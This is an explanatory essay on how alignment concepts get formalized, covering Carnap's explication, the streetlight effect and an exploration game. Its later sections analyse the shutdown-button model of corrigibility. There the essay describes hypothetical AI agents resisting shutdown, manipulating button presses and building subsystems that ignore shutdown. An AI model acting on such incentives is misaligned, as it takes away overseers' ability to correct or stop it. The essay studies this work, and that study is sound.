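# Selection effects in which AI alignment concepts get formalized

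## What formalizing a concept means, and what the selection argument claims

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what people want, including systems that may become more capable than the people in charge of them. Much of the field's reasoning relies on terms that nobody has defined exactly. For example, researchers worry that a system might seek power, deceive its overseers, or lack corrigibility, which is roughly a readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. The goal itself is also hard to define. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* reproduces a passage in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that long specialized in alignment theory, gave the difficulty of specifying "beneficial behavior" as a reason to build agents that learn what to value.

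Some researchers try to define AI alignment concepts mathematically. The selection argument is a reason to doubt that a successful formalization shows the concept had a clear meaning all along. Researchers formalize the concepts that suit the tools they have, so their successes may be a poor guide to the concepts that nobody has formalized.

An informal concept is an idea that people use in argument without an exact definition. A formalization is a mathematical definition proposed for such a concept, usually with theorems about it. For example, goal-directedness is the quality that separates a system trying to bring something about from one that merely reacts. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) defined maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures roughly how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that the system pursues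 some utility function (a numerical scoring of outcomes). They gave algorithms for computing it and proved that it has several desirable properties. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that the measure gives unintuitive results in pathological cases and cannot be computed in others.

The definition is exact whether or not the critics are right. Their complaint about unintuitive results concerns its adequacy. An adequate formalization agrees with the informal concept on the cases that matter, including hard ones. Clarity is a property of the informal concept, which is clear if competent users apply it consistently and it refers to one thing.

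Theorists in alignment often describe their aim as deconfusion. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explains this as making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". In its example, a ten-year-old who wonders what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of "8 plus infinity equals infinity" is confused, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. A twenty-year-old who has studied the later mathematics avoids this confusion without being any cleverer than those mathematicians. Deconfusion need not end in mathematics. MIRI also counts as deconfusion the improvement in conversations about AI risk since 1998, much of which a newcomer can now get from a book in plain prose.

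A concept is tractable if researchers can make progress on it with the mathematical tools they now have, so tractability depends on the date. Michael Faraday explored electromagnetism through intuitions that he could convey only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read them and wrote the theory down in three lines. Archimedes likewise did useful work in calculus long before anyone had formalized it. MIRI generalizes from these cases that researchers can hold mostly correct intuitions for a long time before someone makes them precise. MIRI does not assume that its own intuitions have reached that stage, and admits to being confused about "optimization" and "aiming". But in all its historical examples someone eventually found the formal theory, so the examples omit the intuitions of Faraday's contemporaries that no one ever formalized.

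### Carnap's account of explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the best-known account of what a formalization is supposed to achieve, most fully in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called it explication, which means replacing an inexact concept with an exact one. *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization* (Dutilh Novaes and Reck, 2017) describes three stages: clarifying the informal concept in ordinary language, constructing the exact replacement, and then using the replacement where people used to rely on the original.

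The clarifying stage is easy to skip. De Benedetto (2023) quotes Carnap's instruction to make the informal concept as clear as possible with examples and informal explanations, even though one cannot yet state it exactly. Dutilh Novaes and Reck describe a debate that made slow progress because it lacked this clarification. In 1990 the philosopher John Etchemendy argued that Alfred Tarski's formal definition of logical consequence misses the intuitive notion, but he never spelled out what that notion was.

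Carnap judged an explication by four criteria. Similarity requires that people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, though he allowed considerable differences. Exactness requires explicit rules for using the concept, ideally within a wider system of exact concepts. Fruitfulness depends on how many general statements the concept supports (laws for an empirical concept, theorems for a logical one). Carnap used simplicity only to choose between candidates that do about equally well on the other three criteria, as Justus (2012) notes in *Carnap on concept determination*.

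Carnap used the word "fish" as an example. In everyday speech, a fish was any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced this with a concept Carnap called Piscis, which covers cold-blooded vertebrates that have gills throughout life. The whale is a counterexample to Piscis as an account of the old word, but zoologists kept Piscis because the animals it groups together have far more in common than those the old word covered. Temperature also departs from the everyday idea of warmth. The same bathwater can feel warmer on one day than on another while the thermometer shows no change, and people have learned to trust the thermometer.

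A mismatch with ordinary usage does not by itself make a formalization bad. Dutilh Novaes and Reck distinguish two kinds of mismatch. A definition overgenerates when it admits things that the informal concept excludes, and undergenerates when it excludes things that the informal concept admits. First-order Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, does both, yet mathematicians still find it useful. It overgenerates because structures quite unlike the ordinary whole numbers also satisfy the axioms, and it undergenerates because some truths about the whole numbers do not follow from the axioms.

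A formalization has to resemble the informal concept closely enough to be about the same thing, but differ enough to reveal something new. Dutilh Novaes and Reck call this tension the paradox of adequate formalization. In 1963, P. F. Strawson raised a related objection against Carnap, that replacing an imprecise concept with a precise one changes the subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise only from the vagueness of ordinary language, so nothing of value is lost with the original wording. That reply suits philosophical puzzles better than practical fears. If people fear that an AI system will deceive them, a theorem about a precise concept close to deception helps only as far as the two concepts agree on the dangerous cases. Formalizing an easier version of a concept and letting it stand for the original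 is called substitution.

Carnap's method does not guarantee a single correct answer, as his work on confirmation shows. When scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, they may mean that H is likely given the evidence, so that P(H | E) exceeds some threshold, or that the evidence has made H more likely than before, so that P(H | E) > P(H). Suppose new evidence lowers the probability of a hypothesis from 0.99 to 0.95. With a threshold of 0.9, the evidence confirms the hypothesis in the first sense but counts against it in the second. In 1945 Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap traced this absurd result to a mixture of the two senses. His formalization was successful by most standards, and it showed that the informal concept had been unclear.

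Ecologists face a similar choice in defining ecosystem stability. Justus compares two exact definitions. An ecosystem is Lyapunov stable at an equilibrium x* if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that a system starting within δ of x* stays within ε of it from then on. The ecologist David Tilman instead measures stability by dividing a community's average total biomass by the standard deviation of that total, so communities with smaller fluctuations score higher. A grassland that would settle down if left alone, but that suffers a drought every other year, could be Lyapunov stable and still score badly on Tilman's ratio. The Lyapunov definition lets ecologists use a large body of existing mathematics. But Justus points out that accurate models of real ecosystems are usually unavailable, and that checking the definition directly against field data would strictly require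 watching the system indefinitely.

### A definition that is exact and wrong

In *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth tells an invented story about a bad formalization. In the early twentieth century, people want to measure how much information one variable carries about another. Karl Pearson proposes the square of his correlation coefficient, ρ², which is easy to calculate and has sensible properties. It is zero if neither variable carries information about the other, it is one only if each variable reveals the other completely, and it is symmetric. Engineers at Bell Telephone then use ρ² to design a secure military channel. They make sure that the signal an enemy can observe has zero correlation with the secret message, but the enemy reads the message anyway.

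The engineers had relied on the converse of Pearson's first property. Absence of information guarantees zero correlation, but zero correlation does not guarantee absence of information. A small case is enough to show the gap. Let the secret X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the visible signal be Y = X². The covariance of X and Y is

E[XY] − E[X]·E[Y] = E[X³] − 0 · (2/3) = 0,

so the correlation is exactly zero. Yet an enemy who sees Y = 0 knows that X = 0, and one who sees Y = 1 knows that X is −1 or 1, with even odds. Someone guessing X blind is right one time in three. Someone who has seen Y is right two times in three.

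Claude Shannon's mutual information detects dependence that correlation misses. It is the average number of bits needed to communicate X, minus the average number still needed once the receiver knows Y. Communicating X from scratch takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. Once the receiver has seen Y, communicating X takes zero bits a third of the time and one bit two thirds of the time, or 0.667 bits on average. The mutual information is therefore about 0.92 bits. *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* uses an equivalent formula, the entropy (average bits) of X plus the entropy of Y minus the entropy of the pair, which here gives 1.585 + 0.918 − 1.585 = 0.918 bits.

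Wentworth, who holds that robust definitions exist and can be found, says the error arises because many formulas have Pearson's properties. For instance, the squared correlation between e^X and e^Y is also zero when there is no information, is symmetric, and signals complete information when it equals one. In the example above it is about 0.07 instead of 0, and Pearson's properties give no reason to prefer either number. Shannon's argument about message length, by contrast, leads to only one formula.

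Mutual information suits the engineers' purpose but not every purpose, because it doesn't measure how much computation a reader would need to extract the information. In public-key encryption, the encrypted text and the public key together determine the original message, so their mutual information with the message is as high as it can be. The encryption is still useful because recovering the message should take more computation than an eavesdropper can manage.

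### Selection effects and the streetlight

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when something related to the question filters the cases we see. Nick Bostrom's *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* illustrates this with a fishing net. You catch a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, and wonder whether the pond holds any much smaller ones. If the net cannot hold small fish, the catch does not help you answer that question. A review of Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* gives the example of the *Literary Digest* poll of the 1936 American election, which was biased against Roosevelt's supporters because it relied on telephones.

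The likelihood ratio measures this as how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. With the coarse net, a catch of a hundred large fish is as probable in a pond where half the fish are small as in a pond with no small fish, so the ratio is 1 and the catch doesn't favor either hypothesis. With a net that samples every size equally, the chance of that catch in the first pond is about one in 10³⁰, so it would be overwhelming evidence against half the fish being small.

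The streetlight effect is one way for such a filter to arise. It is named after a joke in which a drunk who dropped his keys in the park looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) opens with this joke and attributes the field's preference for easy problems partly to a selection process among researchers. The drunk finds nothing and may eventually try the park, but a theorist who works on whatever is easiest to formalize often produces a definition and some theorems, and so may have less reason to look elsewhere.

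### The argument in steps

The selection argument applies these ideas to the record of formalized concepts in alignment.

1. Researchers work on concepts that look tractable. A concept that offers no mathematical foothold attracts few serious attempts.
2. Where a concept is hard, researchers publish an easier version under its name. Readers then count the hard concept among those that someone has formalized.
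3. Failed attempts and untried concepts leave little record. A theorist who spends a year failing to define something seldom writes a paper about it, and there is no paper to write about a concept that nobody tried.
4. So successes would appear whether or not informal concepts are generally clear. Even if most were muddled, researchers would find and publish the exceptions, along with easier versions of the rest.
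5. So a run of successes is weak evidence that informal concepts are generally clear. In the terms of the fishing net, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.
6. So those who count successes overrate the field's conceptual progress. They also overrate theory agendas, meaning alignment research programmes whose main outputs are definitions, theorems and conceptual arguments.

Steps 1 to 3 describe how researchers behave, and one can accept any of them while rejecting the others. Step 4 depends on how strongly those habits filter the record. Step 5 concerns informal concepts in general, so close inspection of a particular formalization could still show that its concept was clear. Step 6 also requires that researchers or funders do judge by the count. None of the steps requires that the remaining informal concepts be unclear.

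## Why researchers pick the concepts that look tractable

The selection argument starts from the claim that researchers work on the concepts that look tractable. Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) explains in detail why alignment researchers might do so. It is a postmortem on his hope that the field would settle on shared methods and then progress much faster. He concludes that easy problems have drawn researchers' attention away from problems that humanity's survival may depend on.

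Most of Wentworth's explanation doesn't require anyone to make a mistake. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, with new computer science degrees and a few months of support each. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the evidence its overseers can see is misleading. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. After a few months Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some small but tangible results and feels that he is making progress, so he carries on, and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob's results don't help with the problems that matter, but that is hard to measure, while anyone can see that Bob has produced something.

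This kind of attrition can change a field quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 newcomers split evenly between an easy problem and a hard one. Each year, 80% of the people on the easy problem and 10% of those on the hard problem produce results, and everyone else leaves. After one year, 400 people remain on the easy problem and 50 on the hard one. After two years, 320 and 5 remain, so 98% of the people left are working on the easy problem, even though nobody in the example prefers easy problems or switches to one.

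Wentworth adds a variant for AI companies. A chief executive wants to win the race to advanced AI and also needs a safety strategy. One adviser believes alignment is far too hard to combine with racing. Another holds a view that can, at a stretch, justify racing, and the company adopts a version of it. The company selects ideas for their convenience, which may or may not favour the same ideas as selecting for mathematical ease.

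Wentworth doubts that departures explain everything, because individual newcomers also drift toward easy problems. In his example, Carol, who is also studying latent knowledge, realizes that sensor tampering could, in extreme cases, make failures undetectable, so that researchers could no longer find a problem, fix it and check the fix. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors. She sees no starting point within the first few seconds, flinches, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards, she may say that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, or that an easier version will at least help a little. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she never asks whether the easier problem matters, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

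The evidence for flinching is thin. Wentworth says that a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt reliably produced simplifying assumptions like Carol's. *optimistic assumptions longterm planning and cope* appears to describe the same exercise. Its organizer remembers people announcing 90% confidence in plans that then failed. A later group, which included more experienced AI safety people, did better. One person found the correct plan on the first try, and another failed but had given suitably low odds of success. A third made three attempts at roughly even odds and was surprised each time by what went wrong. These are informal observations of a few people being overconfident about puzzles designed to be solvable, so they lend little support to a claim about how researchers choose problems.

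### The case for choosing easy problems

Wentworth explains why the field is searching under the streetlight, but he mostly takes for granted that it is. He says he won't argue the point because answering every researcher's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages, and he links to other essays instead. His essay therefore offers a plausible mechanism for the first step of the selection argument, but very little data. Wentworth also concedes that the easy problems could be the right ones, since the same people would stay and leave either way.

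Many of Wentworth's critics think researchers are often right to choose tractable problems. A later review beneath *The Field of AI Alignment* says that much of what he calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". The reasoning is based on expected value. Suppose a researcher can spend a year on a problem worth 100 with a 1% chance of success, or on one worth 10 with a 30% chance. The hard problem is worth 1 in expectation and the easy one 3. If the easy problem is worth only 2, its expected value falls to 0.6 and the hard problem is the better choice. Wentworth and his critics can agree on the chances of success and still choose different problems, because they disagree about how much the easier ones matter.

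Critics also object that nobody can work on a hard problem until someone has turned it into a well-defined one. "We have no idea what is going on inside these enormous matrices of numbers" describes a lack of knowledge, but not a task that a researcher could start on. In machine unlearning, the task is to edit a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. That is also hard, but a researcher can propose a method and test whether it works. On this view, tractability is partly something researchers create, and creating it is a large part of their job.

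Two of Carol's excuses look like good technique, because mathematicians routinely add an assumption to see what makes a problem hard, or solve a simpler case to see what a solution might look like. We can't tell from her words alone whether she is flinching or exercising judgement. We would learn more from whether she later drops the assumption and returns to the full problem. Wentworth predicts that anyone argued out of one rationalization will promptly find another. This makes the question harder to settle, because he could count almost any defence as further evidence of flinching.

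The recent history of AI offers some support for working on whatever is tractable. ChatGPT was a version of GPT-3 with additional training, GPT-3 was a much larger GPT-2, and GPT-2's network design grew out of earlier ones. Few of the people who took the early steps could have predicted where they would lead. But developers could run each model and see that it did more than the last. Someone who formalizes an easier relative of a hard concept usually has no comparable way to test whether the result is a step toward the hard one.

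These replies answer the charge that researchers are wasting their time, but they do little to rebut the claim that researchers choose tractable concepts, and several depend on it. If tractability is a good reason to choose a problem, then sensible researchers will choose tractable problems, and the published successes will come mostly from those. Even the best way of choosing problems can therefore filter which concepts get formalized.

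If researchers do move from easy versions of a concept to hard ones, as the defence claims, the selection effect is weaker. Some hard concepts will eventually be formalized, and a concept that looks intractable now may become tractable later. How much weaker the effect is depends on how often researchers return to the hard versions.

### Whether theorists escape

Wentworth mostly criticizes empirical work on current AI systems, and the people he expects to avoid picking problems for their tractability are largely theorists. He has in mind people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, and particularly physicists, who in his experience see ways to make progress on the hard problems when others see none. He thinks this takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, but denies that only theorists ever make progress. His critical reviewer replies that he is wrong about the technical background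 of the people in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and that much of the essay amounts to a preference for physics-style research.

A foothold is often a place where someone can apply a tool they already know. Even if he is right about the physicists, someone who knows more mathematics will find more of these places and have less reason to flinch, but will still tend to start where a tool fits. The maximum entropy measure of goal-directedness, for instance, builds on utility functions, for which decision theorists had already done much of the mathematics. Anyone who wanted to define manipulation had nothing comparable to build on. Recruiting physicists would change which concepts look tractable and might well bring in some important ones, but it would still leave out the concepts for which physicists also have no tool.

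MIRI's early research policy is direct evidence that theorists select problems that look tractable. MIRI (2015) starts by asking what researchers would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for example if they had a great deal of computing power and the goals were very simple. This question leads toward hard problems, and MIRI then keeps those that ordinary AI research is unlikely to address and that people must solve before they can safely leave the rest to a machine. The problems must also be tractable, meaning that "we can do productive mathematical research" on them today. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* repeats this requirement and describes tractable problems as concrete ones that "admit immediate progress".

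MIRI's written rule for choosing problems excluded any problem on which nobody could yet do mathematics, even if it was critical and neglected. Because MIRI wrote the rule down, we don't have to guess at its motives. The rule covers only one organization more than ten years ago, and its other conditions would have excluded plenty of easy but irrelevant mathematics. Even so, MIRI did as much as anyone to establish alignment theory as a subject, and its published work came from problems that had met this rule.

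Alice's story may also be more common in theory than elsewhere. An experimenter whose method fails still has measurements to write up. A theorist who can't find a definition may have only a folder of counterexamples, while a colleague with a theorem has a paper. George Akerlof has described this pressure in economics as a reward for "hard" work over "soft". But people who go into theory may be unusually willing to spend years without results. The arguments on both sides rest on anecdotes. To find out which tendency is stronger, someone would have to follow a group of new theorists and record what each began with and who gave up.

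### A game with five projects

Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, studied the streetlight effect in terms of known rewards rather than ease of search. They asked what happens when researchers know the value of one option but nothing in particular about the rest. They built a mathematical model, tested it in a laboratory and looked for the same pattern in genetics.

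In the model, several people choose among projects of unknown value. Everyone chooses a project, learns the value of each project that somebody chose, and then chooses again. Each person earns the sum of the values of their two choices, and sharing a project doesn't reduce what anyone earns. In an example with five people and five projects, each project is worth 0 with probability 0.6, 5 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.2, so a project that nobody has tried is worth 3 on average.

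With no information at the start, the five people spread out and try all five projects. In the first round each of them expects 3. In the second round everyone moves to the best project that the group has found. At least one project is worth 10 with probability

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.672,

and the best is worth 5 with probability 0.8⁵ − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.250. The second round is therefore worth 10 × 0.672 + 5 × 0.250 ≈ 7.97 to each person, and the whole game about 10.97.

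Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one project is worth 5. Someone who takes it in both rounds earns 10. Someone who explores while the others take the known project expects 3 in the first round. In the second round, the explorer has a 0.2 chance of moving to a project worth 10 and otherwise takes the known 5, for an average of 6. The expected total is 9, which is 1 less than taking the known project twice. Exploring is even less attractive if others explore too, because one of them may find the best project anyway. Everyone therefore takes the known project in both rounds, and the group never finds a project worth 10.

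| What everyone knows at the start | Expected earnings per person | Chance that someone finds a project worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.97 | 0.67 |
| One project is worth 0 | 10.30 | 0.59 |
| One project is worth 5 | 10 | 0 |
| One project is worth 10 | 20 | 1 |

Knowing that one project is a failure does less harm than knowing that one is a moderate success. Part of the drop from 10.97 to 10.30 occurs because one of the five projects is now certain to be worthless. The harm from knowing about a moderate success is more surprising, because a project worth 5 is better than average. If nobody knew which of the five projects was worth 5, people would spread out as before and earn about 11.35 each. Knowing which one it is lowers their earnings by 1.35 each.

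They lose it because they ignore each other's interests, not because they are lazy, frightened or confused about the odds. A lone explorer gives up 1 in expectation, but the other four can also use any discovery and each gains 1, so the group would come out 3 ahead.

The trap occurs only when the known project's value falls in a fairly specific range. With everything else fixed, people explore if it is worth less than 4. If it is worth more than about 5.6, they still never find the best project, but they earn more than they would with no information. Hoelzemann and colleagues also considered a version in which a project pays only the first few people who choose it. The fewer it pays, the more people have to look elsewhere, and if it pays only one, the effect disappears.

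### The laboratory and the genome

In December 2024, Hoelzemann and colleagues ran an online experiment with 180 participants, mostly students. Groups of five searched five mountains for gems, which were topazes 60% of the time, rubies 20% and diamonds 20%. In a typical round, a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. Some groups started with no information, and others saw what one mountain contained.

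Groups shown the location of a ruby earned about 5% less than groups given no information. In rounds that had a diamond, groups without information always found it, and seeing a ruby lowered that rate by 56 percentage points. Seeing a topaz made no significant difference. In the model, fully rational players who have seen a ruby never find a diamond, so the participants explored more than it predicts. Less risk-averse participants were more likely to leave the ruby and look elsewhere.

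Competition reduced the harm from the ruby, as the theory predicts. When only the first three people to choose a mountain were paid, the ruby cut the chance of finding a diamond by about 24 percentage points, though this estimate barely meets a weak standard of statistical significance. When only the first person was paid, the ruby had no effect on exploration or discovery.

The genetics data cover searches for the genes that cause human diseases. Tangier disease, a rare disorder that leaves patients with very little HDL cholesterol, shows the pattern. In 1982 researchers found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1 and concentrated on it. Mutations in another gene, ABCA1, cause the disease, but nobody discovered this until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, an inherited disorder of the colon, turned up only weak leads, so researchers searched more widely and found the cause in 1991. The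 two diseases had similar numbers of publications.

To see whether this holds generally, Hoelzemann and colleagues used a database that scores the evidence linking genes to diseases. They compared diseases whose best lead by 2000 was middling with diseases whose leads were all weak. Their introduction reports that, across 3,864 diseases, a middling early lead made a breakthrough 16 percentage points less likely and delayed it by 2.8 years on average. The detailed results cover 5,519 diseases and show smaller effects, about 11 points and 1.7 years. The paper's own tables support these smaller figures.

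A disease with a middling lead might have no better gene to find. Hoelzemann and colleagues checked this by looking only at diseases for which someone had found a strong gene by 2019, and the delay remained. They also tried to isolate cause and effect by using the fact that many human genes have a counterpart in laboratory mice. Those genes are cheaper to study, and whether they matter for a particular disease is largely luck. This method gives much larger effects, 60 points and almost 16 years, but its comparison group includes diseases whose breakthrough had already come by 2000, so part of that gap comes from how the group was defined.

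### From known payoffs to mathematical ease

In the model, every project is equally easy to try, and the known one attracts people because they can see its value. A theorist choosing a concept, by contrast, can often tell which ones her mathematics can handle, but not how much formalizing any of them would help AI safety. So the model doesn't directly support the claim that researchers choose concepts because they are easy to formalize.

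The model fits better once someone has successfully defined a concept. A published definition with a few theorems offers other theorists a fairly reliable return, since they can extend it, correct it or compute it in new cases. Working on a concept with no accepted definition offers a small chance of a much better result, a definition everybody can use. Under the model, theorists would gather around the existing definition. This prediction is weaker than it looks, because the payoff they can see is a publication. The definition's value for safety might be 5, 10 or 0, and they may disagree about it for years.

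The model also bears on Wentworth's remedy. Its players are already perfectly rational, so replacing them with cleverer people who face the same odds would change nothing. But if the chance that an untried project is worth 10 rose from 0.2 to 0.3, and the chance that it is worthless fell from 0.6 to 0.5, a lone explorer would expect 10.5 and choose to explore. Recruiting physicists could therefore work if they really do have a better chance on the hard problems. Paying people to explore would also work, whether or not they were physicists.

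It is hard to say how much alignment theorists compete with each other. If the first person to define a concept gets nearly all the credit, latecomers have reason to try something else. In science generally, the penalty for coming second seems modest. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite a finding that follow-on projects receive about 79% as many citations as similar projects that got there first. In their genetics data, the effect was largest for the diseases with the fewest scientists, at about 17 points. There was no clear effect for the most crowded diseases, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large one. Alignment theory is a small field, so the less crowded diseases are the closer comparison. It may also have more concepts than people to work on them, whereas the model assumes at least one person per project.

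In the study, having a mouse counterpart is the closest analogue to being easy to formalize. Genes with a mouse counterpart entered the scientific literature 2.6 years earlier than other genes, and scientists were about 27% more likely to have explored them before 2000, so researchers demonstrably took up the easier subjects first. A mouse counterpart has little to do with whether a gene causes a given disease, so choosing by convenience gave geneticists an early sample that was roughly neutral on that question. Theorists who choose by ease may get a less neutral sample. A concept is sometimes easy to formalize because it was clear to begin with, so clear concepts will be overrepresented among the ones they choose.

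## How an easier version takes the place of a hard concept

Hard concepts sometimes get definitions too. According to the second step of the selection argument, researchers often manage this by substitution.

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who trained in theoretical computer science, has described how someone acting in good faith can end up replacing a hard concept with an easier one. A researcher spends months on an informal argument, then a colleague finds a weak point and there is nothing to show for the work. Mathematics looks safer, because nobody can take away a proof. So the researcher rushes to an improvised formula and starts proving things about it. Relieved to be doing real mathematics again, they never check carefully whether the formula fits the idea. Shimi calls this obsessive formalization and gives his own work as an example. He had proposed a formal account of goal-directedness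 based on behaviour, and had argued that he could clarify the concept without studying its applications. He later decided that he was wrong about both. John Wentworth had pointed out the problem with the definition, and their discussion prompted Wentworth's essay with the invented story about Pearson's correlation.

Shimi also warns against judging such definitions by sophistication, elegance and generality, as mathematicians judge theorems. If an elegant definition loses a crucial detail of the concept, he counts that against it. He adds that philosophers and social scientists may need the opposite advice, because they tend to formalize too little.

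This is one person's account of his own habits. The evidence is better for corrigibility and power-seeking, because researchers wrote down both the informal idea and the mathematics.

### From corrigibility to a shutdown button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. The agent must at least let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and preferably help them, and it must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage. It must preserve people's ability to correct it, even when it builds new systems or rewrites itself. Ideally, it would behave as if it understood that it might be flawed, but Soares and colleagues wrote that they were not close to formalizing that.

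An agent maximizing almost any utility function will score higher if it keeps running and keeps that function, so it has a reason to resist correction. Adding a penalty for deception doesn't remove that reason, and the agent gains by finding ways to influence people that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover.

Soares and colleagues then turned to what they called a "small, formalized model". The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts once more. The programmers start with two utility functions. U_N describes the agent's normal work and may contain mistakes, while U_S rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single function U with five properties:

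1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it.
4. It builds new agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it maximizes U_N.

The shutdown-button model already leaves out much of the informal idea of corrigibility. The programmers can stop the agent but cannot change its goals. The agent doesn't have to repair a broken button, and manipulation matters only if it affects whether someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues acknowledged that they did not expect to attach literal shutdown buttons to real agents, and that even the "shut down" in their model was hard to define. For example, an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it suddenly let go of the machinery, but if it took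 the building apart first, it could keep running for days.

### Making the agent indifferent

The simplest approach is to give the agent a fixed reward for shutting down. Suppose it expects a reward of 10 from its normal work. If the reward for shutting down is 4, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If it is 20, the agent gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects change. If it wins a lottery, for example, it can expect more than 10 from staying on, so it again has a reason to prevent shutdown.

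Utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong devised, adjusts the payment as prospects change. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, a₁ is the agent's first action and

U = U_N if nobody presses the button,

U = U_S + f(a₁) if someone does,

where f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The correction f(a₁) adds the utility the agent would have expected from normal work and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent's expected utility from a₁ is therefore E[U_N | no press; a₁] whether or not anyone presses the button.

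This agent does shut down on command. Once someone has pressed the button, f(a₁) is a constant, so the agent chooses the final action with the highest U_S. Soares and colleagues proved that it won't give up any U_N utility, however little, merely to change the probability of a press. But it can still have incentives to prevent or cause one.

Suppose U_N gives the agent 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] rises to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, as if arranging a shutdown after tails prevented tails. If someone had already installed an arm that presses the button on heads, the agent would remove it, raising its expected utility from 0 to 5.

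The proof had relied on a stand-in for manipulation, which covered only actions that require the agent to give something up and that change the probability of a press. Soares and colleagues had warned that many manipulative actions don't have this form, and building the arm is one of them. They found the gap by looking for a counterexample to the original property.

The agent also has no reason to make new systems obey the button. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery, and making the machines stop on command takes a little extra effort. Its expected utility depends only on what happens if nobody presses the button, so it won't make the effort, however low machines that keep going would score on U_S. It maximizes U_N as the fifth property requires, but in an undesirable way, as though it were certain that nobody would ever press the button. *Utility indifference*, an entry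 on Arbital, a website that explained alignment ideas, lists preserving the switch through self-modification as one goal of this research, but the 2015 version did not achieve it.

The attempt didn't produce an adequate formalization, but it was useful because it exposed an unclear point in the informal idea. Making new systems obey the button takes resources that the agent could use for its normal work, and the five properties, which Soares and colleagues called intuitive, don't settle how much the agent should devote to it. An agent that preserved the button "at all costs" might check it over and over and do nothing else.

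### What the later proofs cover

Much of the later mathematical work studied the shutdown problem instead of corrigibility as a whole. One statement of the problem, written for decision theorists, keeps three conditions: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. It has no separate condition on new agents that the agent creates.

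*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) presents a complete formal solution "in the off-switch game", in which an assistant and a human each see part of a situation. The assistant can send a message, and then it acts at once, switches itself off, or waits for approval. If it waits, the human either approves the action or switches the assistant off.

Nayebi gives the assistant five sources of utility, in order of priority: waiting, leaving the switch as it is, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The first is worth +1 if the assistant waits and −1 if it does anything else, and the weights are set so that the lower priorities cannot outweigh it. With weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and task utility between −1 and 1, the assistant loses 2 × 7 = 14 by acting without approval. By Nayebi's condition on the weights, the most it could gain from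 telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task is 8 + 3 + 2 = 13, so it waits.

Nayebi proves that, for a single round, every optimal assistant has all the properties that Soares and colleagues listed except the one about new agents. In a model with many rounds, Nayebi adds that property, but does so by stipulating that any agent the assistant creates has the same values. This removes the choice the agent had in the construction example, where it decided what software to write and had no reason to make that software obey.

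The many-round theorem bounds the probability that the assistant acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. It allows for errors in what the assistant has learned and how well it plans, but its assumptions are demanding. Let γ be the discount factor, which is how much a reward in the next round counts compared with the same reward now. Nayebi assumes that each of three safety margins exceeds 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest possible weighted task utility. The margin for caution is smaller than its own weight, w. But B is larger than 4w, because the three weights above caution are all larger. The assumption therefore requires

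w > 8wγ/(1 − γ), and so γ < 1/9.

The theorem covers only assistants that give the next round less than a ninth of the weight they give the present one. With γ = 0.1, ten rounds multiply an assistant's errors by about 1.1 billion before they enter the bound, though the bound is zero if the assistant makes no errors.

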